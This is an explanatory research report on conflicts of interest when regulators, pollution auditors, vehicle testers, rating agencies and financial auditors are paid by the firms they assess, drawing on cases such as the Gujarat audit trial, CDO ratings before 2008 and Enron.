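Maryanne Demasi reported in the BMJ in 2022 that fees cover much of the budget of the drug regulators in Europe, Britain and Australia. These shares can't be used to rank regulators by leniency, because they depend partly on what else each agency does. Suppose two agencies each spend $100 million on drug reviews and collect $80 million of it from companies. The first does nothing else, so fees make up 80 percent of its budget. The second also spends $100 million in tax money on food inspections, so its share is only 40 percent, even though its drug reviewers depend on the companies just as much.

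The share of funding that comes from fees also doesn't reflect the terms of payment. If the fees expire next year and the companies have a say in renewing them, a regulator that gets only a fifth of its money from fees may be more vulnerable than one that relies on a permanent levy.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) offers a more useful comparison, though it doesn't examine fees or include Australia. It covers 3,312 drug approvals in the United States and 4,871 in Europe, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. The regulators have different targets for an ordinary review, such as 300 days in the United States, 210 in the European Union and 360 in Japan, yet approvals surged in December almost everywhere. December had 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent in the other countries combined, compared with the roughly 8 percent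 expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year.

Approvals also rose at the end of each month, as well as before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. The formal targets can't explain this, because they run from the date of each application. Companies also don't seem to time their applications to get a December decision. Cohen and colleagues think officials simply want to finish their pending work.

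Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more adverse effects in the United States and Europe, where such data were available. The economists roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited from getting the drugs sooner. If the pattern is real, abolishing fee deadlines would not stop regulators from rushing.

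Cohen and colleagues argue that rushed officials tend to approve drugs rather than refuse them because people notice the number of approvals immediately, while harm takes years to appear. The FDA often mentions how many drugs it has approved when it asks Congress for its annual appropriation, so tax funding can reward approvals too.

A better international test would compare several regulators' decisions on the same drug, as Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal examinations of the same bank. Companies often seek approval for one drug in many countries. Researchers would need to compare decisions made at about the same time, because a regulator that decides later may have more data.

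### The renewal due in 2027

Congress has renewed the act six times, and the current version expires on September 30, 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate the fees and what the agency will do in return, and Congress then passes a law to put the agreement into effect. Everyone involved treats this law as one that "must pass" because so much of the FDA's money depends on it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026).

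The industry gets far more of the FDA's time in these talks than patients do. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page has records of 57 sessions with industry from November 4, 2025 to January 8, 2026. Fourteen dealt with reviews before approval and six with the safety of drugs already on sale. Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026* that there were 127 negotiating sessions by the end.

Patient and consumer groups had seven consultation meetings. At the sixth, in April 2026, they raised concerns about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA (2026). The FDA used the seventh, which lasted half an hour, to confirm that the negotiations with industry were over.

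The proposed agreement, which the FDA published in August 2026, would run from fiscal 2028 to 2032. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes several changes to how the FDA handles faults at drug factories, a common reason for refusing an application. A company could discuss its factories with the FDA three to six months before applying. It could meet the agency again after an inspection, and the FDA could then extend its deadline once, by three months. An outside assessor would also study how to reduce avoidable refusals.

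The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports these changes and says that the FDA refuses too many applications that it eventually approves. If companies used renewal to seek leniency, they would probably press for fewer refusals. But a company that repairs its factory before the inspectors arrive has not been treated leniently, and a three-month extension would give reviewers less reason to rush.

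Other proposals would use the fees for industrial policy. Companies would pay half the application fee if they ran at least one early trial in the United States, and only American firms would qualify for the small-business waiver. Congress would have to approve both changes.

According to Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, the agreement is also shorter and cheaper than its predecessor and provides for less hiring, for the first time in thirty years. A smaller fee would make the FDA less dependent on industry. But if the agency has too few reviewers to meet its deadlines, they may rush more, which is another possible cause of leniency.

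FDA officials and industry representatives presented the proposals together at a public meeting on September 16, 2026, according to the agenda of FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2026). The agency must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027 (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). If the FDA becomes more lenient to secure renewal, it should refuse fewer drugs in the months before a deal than in the months after. Even a large effect would be hard to detect, because there have been only six past renewals and the rules changed after each one.

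Steven Grossman, a consultant on drug regulation, says in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fee buys timely reviews and more reviewers, but "It does not buy yes." Companies have recently had more trouble with changes in the FDA's leadership. While the same fee agreement was in force, the agency reversed guidance on rare disease treatments that it had given under earlier leaders, then changed some of its recommendations again after the commissioner, Marty Makary, left in spring 2026.

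## What changes when private inspectors are no longer chosen and paid by the firms they inspect?

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with private pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors, the auditors reported much more honestly and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. But the new rules also included surprise checks on the auditors' work, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Research on car testing and on audits of suppliers' factories provides a little evidence on this.

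### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court for letting industry dump effluent into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the trial. The High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to have a private audit every year. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, continued its own inspections.

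*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the client-pays audit system. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution and report to the plant and the board. The court had added safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

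The safeguards achieved little. Before the trial, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The three-year limit didn't solve the problem either, because a plant could still drop a strict auditor whenever it liked. The fixed terms that Moore and colleagues proposed for financial auditors would not allow this.

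### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Working with the board, the researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor assigned by lottery. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these "back-checks" took place within ten days of the audit visit. Auditors knew that back-checks were possible, but the researchers set no penalty for a bad result in the first year.

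In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same visits to a sample of the plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

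### How far the auditors' readings were from the truth

The legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, and that 73 percent had readings between 75 and 100 percent of it. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

Accurate readings can bunch just below a limit, because a plant that wants to save money will clean up only as much as it must. But if that explained the pattern here, the colleges' readings should have bunched there too, and they did not.

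The colleges also found more plants to be very clean than the auditors did. Auditors seem to have written down a figure slightly below the limit instead of paying for a measurement, even when the true figure would have made the plant look better. Some of the false reporting was therefore done to avoid work rather than to help the client.

The table combines several air and water pollutants. The percentages are approximate, because they come from the researchers' regression estimates.

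| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting by auditors, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The last row is easier to interpret for a single pollutant. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. Under-reporting by 0.30 standard deviations would hide about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

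In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules, so the result isn't explained by better auditors joining the new scheme. This comparison within firms is less precise when it also uses the back-checks, because far fewer readings have one.

This looks like deliberate misreporting rather than the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues think is more common among professionals. An auditor who sincerely misjudges pollution should do so under both sets of rules, and inventing a measurement is a deliberate act. However, pollution readings leave less room for honest disagreement than company accounts do, so financial auditors could still be biased without knowing it.

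### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again at both groups of plants, whether or not a plant had submitted an audit. This mattered because roughly 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to submit one.

Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28 percent fall in air and water pollutants, which makes the air result sound more certain than it was.

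A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also make the estimated fall larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of breaking the rules.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from plants far above it, which fits how the board punished violations. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to do so.

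The researchers estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the damage from pollution and leave out some of the cost of reducing pollution.

### Which part of the package worked?

The new rules changed who chose and paid the auditor, the size of the fee, how often audits were checked, and the reward for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to do little alone. For example, paying auditors from a central pool wouldn't stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor if they could still choose one.

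The costs suggest that independence from the plant would not have been enough to make auditors do the work properly. An auditor who used to skip the measurements and now did the full work received about 21,000 rupees more per plant but spent about 26,000 more on travel, sampling and analysis. An auditor who took the higher fee and still skipped the measurements could keep the whole 21,000. Honest work in Gujarat therefore still cost the auditor 26,000 rupees, whereas in the earlier pay-off example it cost nothing once the client could not dismiss the auditor. Random assignment removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, but the reason to do the work properly came from the back-checks.

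There is some direct evidence that the bonus had an effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, with no similar rise at the other plants. This evidence is weaker than that from the trial itself because the bonus began at the same time for everyone under the new rules. The lottery also reassigned auditors then, so a new auditor may have reported what the last one had overlooked.

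The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. At plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise visit from the colleges. If that finding is right, checking auditors' work can reduce leniency even when clients still choose and pay their auditors.

The trial also provides little evidence about the effect of industry money itself. The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the plants under the new rules did not fund their own audits. To isolate the effect of payment, a trial would need to assign auditors to two groups of plants, with the same fee and checks in both, and have the plants pay in one group and an outside source pay in the other.

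### What Gujarat and India did next

In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecking, but the High Court did not give the permission they needed until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits which plant. According to J-PAL, the plants pay for the audits again, at a fixed price.

The board did not adopt the back-checks. In 2019, 3ie found that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending someone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were feasible. 3ie thinks the obstacle may have been a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Gujarat has therefore kept the parts of the package that make auditors independent, without the back-checks that gave them a reason to measure. There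 seems to be no published study of how accurate its audits are now.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but changed nothing. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. One rule requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random. Another lists, among an auditor's tasks, audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the firm behind the project. It isn't clear how the two rules fit together.

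The rules leave the size and payment of audit fees to later guidelines. They require the agency that runs the system to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include remeasuring a sample of sites. That agency will be the National Productivity Council, a body under the commerce ministry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*. A legal critique, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

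### Car owners who can go elsewhere

Vehicle testing helps separate the effect of choosing an inspector from the effect of paying one. A driver who pays a private garage to test a car's exhaust wants the car to pass, while other people breathe most of the fumes. The driver pays whether the town has one garage or ten, but can leave a strict garage much more easily when there are ten.

In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder counted 27 American states that licensed several private firms to test vehicles and 11 that ran the stations themselves. They cite Hubbard's 1998 and 2002 studies among the academic evidence that private inspectors fraudulently pass vehicles. An inspector can do this by testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's or by diverting exhaust away from the equipment.

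Pierce and Snyder found that the number of results dropped sharply at the legal limit, much as in Gujarat. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Some owners may have had repairs done in time, but such a sudden improvement makes manipulation likely.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether competition makes such leniency worse. It used data from 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations and found that stations with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The risk of losing customers gives stations a reason to be lenient, which makes competition a more convincing explanation for the higher pass rates than the possibility that places with many stations might have newer cars.

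*Customer-Driven Misconduct* argues that the problem is greatest where rules restrict price competition, presumably because stations that can't lower their prices can still attract customers by making tests easier to pass. A fixed fee like Gujarat's could therefore backfire if firms could still choose their inspectors.

In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin found that vehicle testing stations in Chile began misreporting as soon as they had to compete. Giving each local market to a single operator, so that drivers could no longer choose between stations, lowered approval rates and permanently reduced vehicle emissions without making the service worse. Firms could still compete beforehand for the right to run a market. Drivers remained the customers throughout, so leniency seems to have depended more on their ability to go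 elsewhere than on their being the customers.

### Does it matter whether the buyer or the supplier pays?

Many large companies require their supplier factories to follow a code of conduct and rely on private auditors to check that they do. Either the buyer or the supplier may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

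Leniency toward paying clients would produce this pattern, but the companies did not decide at random who would pay. A buyer may be more willing to pay for an audit of a factory it is worried about, and such a factory would probably have more violations. A buyer may also prefer a clean report, since a bad one may force it to drop a cheap supplier. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, although it covers far more places.

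According to the summary of *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, audit teams also found fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when all the members were men, and when the team had been to that supplier before. Inexperience is a separate problem from leniency, so a company that switched from supplier-paid to buyer-paid audits might gain very little if the auditors were poorly trained.

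The result for repeat visits is consistent with auditors becoming more lenient with factories they know. It could also mean that some factories had corrected the problems the team found last time.

### The certificate for the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at a mine owned by Vale near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 272 people, including two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable. A mine owner must give the mining regulator such a declaration from a specialised auditor twice a year, and must stop operating the dam without one (Último Segundo, *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho*, 2026).

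Refusing to certify the dam would have been expensive for Vale, and perhaps for TÜV SÜD too. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), people suing TÜV SÜD in Munich cite internal documents from May 2018 in which employees reportedly warned that the company could lose contracts with Vale if it refused. If the claimants' description is accurate, the documents are rare direct evidence of an inspector weighing the loss of a client.

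The technical dispute is about the dam's safety factor, which compares its strength with the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1.0 is about to fail. TÜV SÜD based its declaration on a factor of 1.09, and a court-appointed expert will assess whether that was enough, according to Folhapress's *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports an allegation that employees switched to faulty calculation methods after the dam fell short. Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais say the declaration was false and the safety risks were known at the time.

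No court has yet decided whether they are right. State prosecutors charged two companies and 16 people in February 2020, but a dispute over jurisdiction lasted until December 2022, according to the human rights organisation ECCHR (2026). Hearings in a federal court began in February 2026 and should continue until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. In January, Agência Brasil (2026) listed 15 people who could face trial, 11 from Vale and four from TÜV SÜD. A higher court reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive in April, Agência Brasil reported.

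In Germany, 1,456 survivors and relatives of victims, along with two towns, are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD. The Munich court began hearing company engineers on 2 December 2026 and will probably not rule until 2027. Munich prosecutors have still brought no criminal charges, according to ECCHR, and the deadline for doing so may pass.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says its subsidiary followed Brazilian rules, the dam was stable when the engineers certified it, and nobody has proved that the certificate caused the disaster. It also points to a November 2018 inspection in which the Brazilian authorities raised no safety concerns. If that inspection was thorough, officials who did not depend on Vale for contracts also missed the danger.

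## Do credit-rating agencies and financial auditors favour the clients who pay them?

Credit-rating agencies seem to favour the issuers who pay them. S&P's ratings of American company bonds rose modestly after it began charging issuers, and the big agencies were much more generous with complex securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The evidence on financial auditors is mixed. It is also harder to collect, because only one firm audits a company's accounts, whereas two agencies often rate the same bond and their ratings can be compared.

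### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's scale starts at AAA, the safest, and goes down through AA, A and BBB to riskier grades. A company with a higher rating can usually borrow more cheaply. American agencies used to charge investors for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings before S&P did, so for a time issuers paid for Moody's ratings while investors paid for S&P's ratings of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers, then rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed.

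The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

Using Moody's as a benchmark largely rules out a change in the economy as the explanation, since that should have affected both agencies. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or had lower credit quality. These are the bonds on which an agency would gain most from being generous, or an issuer would gain most from pressing for a better rating. This pattern makes it less likely that S&P's ratings rose because it changed its methods in 1974 for some unrelated reason.

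The most important rival explanation is that issuers told S&P more once they were its clients. A rating that rises because the agency has learned more about the issuer isn't lenient. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that when issuer-paid agencies gave more optimistic ratings, the companies tended to earn higher profits later. Issuer-paid agencies' default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

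That is a serious challenge, because the ratings should have become less accurate if S&P had merely started favouring issuers. However, better information should lower some ratings and raise others. It would raise the average only if issuers mostly passed on good news, or if S&P had previously given bonds lower ratings because it knew too little about them. S&P may well have become both better informed and somewhat more generous.

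Evidence on long-standing clients is more consistent with generous ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. If the higher ratings had come from the agency knowing these companies better, the companies should have defaulted less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

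### How honest ratings become inflated

Shopping can inflate the ratings that investors see even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies independently assess a bond that deserves an A. Each is equally likely to rate it one notch too high (A+), correctly (A) or one notch too low (A−), so no agency is biased and each one's errors cancel out over many bonds.

Now suppose the issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the highest. The published rating will be A+ unless none of the agencies has erred upwards, and the chance of that is ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔, or about 30 percent. The rating is therefore too high about 70 percent of the time. It is too low only when all three agencies err downwards, which happens once in 27 cases. On average it is two-thirds of a notch too high:

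(19 × 1 + 7 × 0 + 1 × −1) ÷ 27 = ⅔

With two agencies, the average error would be four-ninths of a notch. With three agencies whose errors were two notches instead of one, the average would be one and a third notches. If the agencies always agreed, the issuer would gain nothing by choosing between them.

The complexity of securities may explain why issuers paid for ratings for three decades before inflated ratings became a crisis. Writing for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp argue that agencies give simple bonds nearly identical ratings, so issuers might as well publish them all. Agencies disagree more about complex securities, which makes it worthwhile for issuers to shop for the best rating. Complexity also makes it easier for an agency to bend its judgement under pressure, and Skreta and Veldkamp warn that addressing only the shopping or only the pressure probably won't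 be enough.

Investors could correct for shopping if they knew how many ratings an issuer had asked for. In the example, they would subtract two-thirds of a notch. But before the crisis, a bank that disliked a preliminary rating could pay a small fee to end the contract, and investors would never see the rating.

### Mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices, called tranches. The safest tranche is paid first and usually gets a AAA rating. Since investors accept a lower return on AAA debt, the bank wants that tranche to be as large as possible. The rating agencies let banks use their rating software for free, so a bank often knew the likely result before it applied.

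Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one major agency's model with the ratings it gave to 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. In 84 percent of them, the AAA tranche was larger than the model allowed. The average addition was 12.1 percent of the CDO.

The agency increased the AAA share most for the weakest CDOs. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, that share was 42.6 percent, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing for the fifth with the largest share. CDOs with larger additions later suffered more downgrades, and the published version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports the same pattern.

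Honest mistakes in the agencies' models can't explain why the agency went beyond its own model. Many people blamed the crisis on these mistakes, which included underestimating how many borrowers would default at the same time. The CDOs with larger additions also did worse, which should not have happened if the agency had been using favourable facts that the model left out. Griffin and Tang also found that neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance explained the additions.

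Competition is a more convincing explanation. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested whether banks were choosing between honest ratings or agencies were bending their standards to win business, which economists call "catering". Across 716 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) rated by both Moody's and S&P, the agencies' assumptions about how strongly defaults would be correlated differed by 57 percent on average, yet their final AAA ratings were nearly always the same.

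Moody's and S&P reached agreement by moving towards the more generous agency. When Moody's assumptions allowed a AAA tranche 10 percent larger than S&P's, S&P added about 7 percent to its own model's result, and Moody's added 3.5 percent when S&P's assumptions were more generous by the same amount. The agencies didn't discuss their ratings with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what the other was likely to give.

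In a larger set of 2,790 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues found that those with two AAA ratings were less safe than those with only one. If banks had merely been shopping among honest agencies, the CDOs with two should have been safer, since both agencies had approved them. In an earlier study, *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found more downgrades among tranches with only one rating, which they took as a sign of shopping. Their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, so the later result is probably more reliable. Shopping and lenient rating both depend on the bank's freedom to go elsewhere. One former Moody's manager told the government's inquiry into the crisis about rejecting a questionable deal, after which the banker got the AAA ratings from other agencies.

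Comparisons within S&P also suggest leniency. Earlier work cited by Griffin and colleagues found that the S&P group that rated new CDOs used more favourable assumptions than the group that monitored them afterwards. Both groups worked for the same issuer-paid company, but only the first helped it win new business.

None of these studies observed what would have happened if investors had paid. A study by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund comes somewhat closer to testing this by comparing types of debt. According to a summary by the Review of Finance, agencies gave the most generous ratings to the types that earned them the most. CDOs and similar products brought in 2.5 times as much rating revenue as corporate bonds in 2005. Those products are also harder to rate, so the link with revenue doesn't prove that money caused the generous ratings.

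### Are investors better customers?

Egan-Jones is a small American agency that gets most of its business from investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones began rating it too. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation, since a rival's rating could expose its mistakes. But Griffin and colleagues cite a finding by Becker and Milbourn that competition from Fitch, a third issuer-paid agency, led Moody's and S&P to inflate their ratings. Whether competition improves ratings may therefore depend on whether the agencies are competing for the same customers.

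But Egan-Jones's own ratings are not consistently better. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared them with those of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Differences between agencies can evidently matter more than who pays them.

Investors sometimes want lenient ratings too. An insurance company must hold more capital against a bond with a lower rating, so it may prefer a risky, high-yield bond with an inflated rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields.

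Much larger sums now depend on "private letter" ratings, which an agency shows only to the investor who pays for them. American life insurers held $478 billion of bonds with such ratings in 2025, about ten times as much as before a reform of their capital rules. In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) found that the insurers facing the largest increases in required capital expanded their use of private ratings the most. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted about as often as publicly rated bonds three notches lower. Drexler and Polacek warn against measuring rating inflation by yields alone, because investors also demand higher returns on bonds that are hard to sell.

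Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) describes another study that found private ratings more inflated and less accurate than public ones. KBRA, a rating agency with an interest in the answer, has published a response that examines the study's methods.

These results are consistent with the evidence from 1974. Investors who wanted to know whether a bond was safe had reason to pay for a strict rating, but an insurer that needs a rating to satisfy its regulator benefits from a lenient one, much as an issuer does.

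### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen approved accounts for Enron that left out debts and losses the company had moved to partnerships it treated as separate businesses. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and it went bankrupt the next month.

In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from providing it with other services. Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to keep it. An internal email that Congress later released shows that they discussed Enron's aggressive accounting and the possibility that fees from Enron would reach $100 million a year.

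Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as an investigation approached, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients. The case shows that partners weighed fees against risk, but not whether Andersen's consulting work for Enron influenced them, because the audit fee alone gave the firm a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

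### Do consulting fees weaken audits?

New disclosure rules in 2001 required companies to publish what they paid their auditors, which let researchers study many companies at once. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002), used these figures to look for signs that companies were manipulating their profits. One sign was a profit that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. Another was unusually large "discretionary accruals", the accounting estimates that managers can use to shift profit from one year to another.

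Both signs were more common at companies that paid their auditors more for consulting and other non-audit services, and less common at companies that paid more for the audit itself. The second finding does not fit well with the idea that any payment from the client buys leniency, though a higher audit fee may pay for more thorough work. Share prices also tended to fall when a company disclosed high non-audit fees. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that the researchers considered this only "modest evidence" that investors were worried about audit quality.

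DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam reached a different conclusion in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002). They studied companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to warn that a company might not survive. Managers dread this "going-concern" warning because it can frighten off lenders and suppliers.

Both results could be correct, because the two studies looked at different decisions. If a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit report, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, and investors may sue. A generous accounting estimate is much harder to prove wrong. An auditor who cared only about money might therefore accept a generous estimate but still warn that the company might go bankrupt.

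Neither study assigned consulting contracts at random. A company that is growing quickly or buying other businesses may need more advice and have accounts that are harder to judge. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew found that the results of Frankel and colleagues were sensitive to the design of the tests. The case against consulting fees is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that rating agencies inflated CDO ratings.

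### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In 2002, before researchers had reached agreement, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and most internal auditing. Auditors can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it in advance. The committee, rather than the managers, must hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The lead partner must hand over the account after five years.

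The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, to inspect auditors' work. It must inspect the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

The client company still chooses and pays its auditor, and can dismiss it. In the earlier example of an auditor considering a false report, banning consulting would cut the cost of honesty from 180 to 60, but lying would still cost only 25. If inspections also raised the cost of lying to 100, honesty would cost less than lying. Inspections alone would not be enough, because honesty would still cost 180.

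These reforms would do less about unconscious bias, because the firm can keep the client for decades even though the lead partner changes.

### Why payment has stronger effects in some cases

An auditor who approves false accounts can face ruinous lawsuits. DeFond and colleagues thought that the threat of lawsuits and lost reputation explained why consulting fees had no visible effect on auditors' going-concern warnings. Rating agencies faced less legal risk before the 2008 financial crisis, because American courts often treated ratings as opinions with the same protection as journalism.

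Reputation protects the public better when mistakes are discovered quickly and customers can go elsewhere. A CDO could take years to fail, and the big agencies' ratings were so similar that no agency looked unusually bad.

Public inspection helps only if inspectors can recognise leniency. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found no evidence that the company lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang note that a review of more than two million emails had turned up little beyond a few embarrassing messages. The pattern of leniency became clear only when researchers compared hundreds of ratings with the agency's own model. PCAOB inspectors can instead examine the work behind a particular audit, which makes skipped steps easier to find.

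The size of the client matters too. A bank that brings a large agency dozens of CDOs has much more power over it than a company that issues a bond every few years. Griffin and colleagues cite work by He, Qian and Strahan, who found that larger issuers of mortgage securities received more favourable ratings and that their securities later performed worse. But a client's share of total revenue can understate its influence. Enron provided less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet it was crucial to the Houston partners who handled the account.

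To limit rating agencies' dependence on any one client, the SEC bars an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10 percent or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. In late 2025 an insurance company asked the rating agency Egan-Jones for so many ratings that the insurer would have exceeded the limit, according to the SEC's order. Egan-Jones asked for a temporary exemption, which the SEC refused in March 2026.

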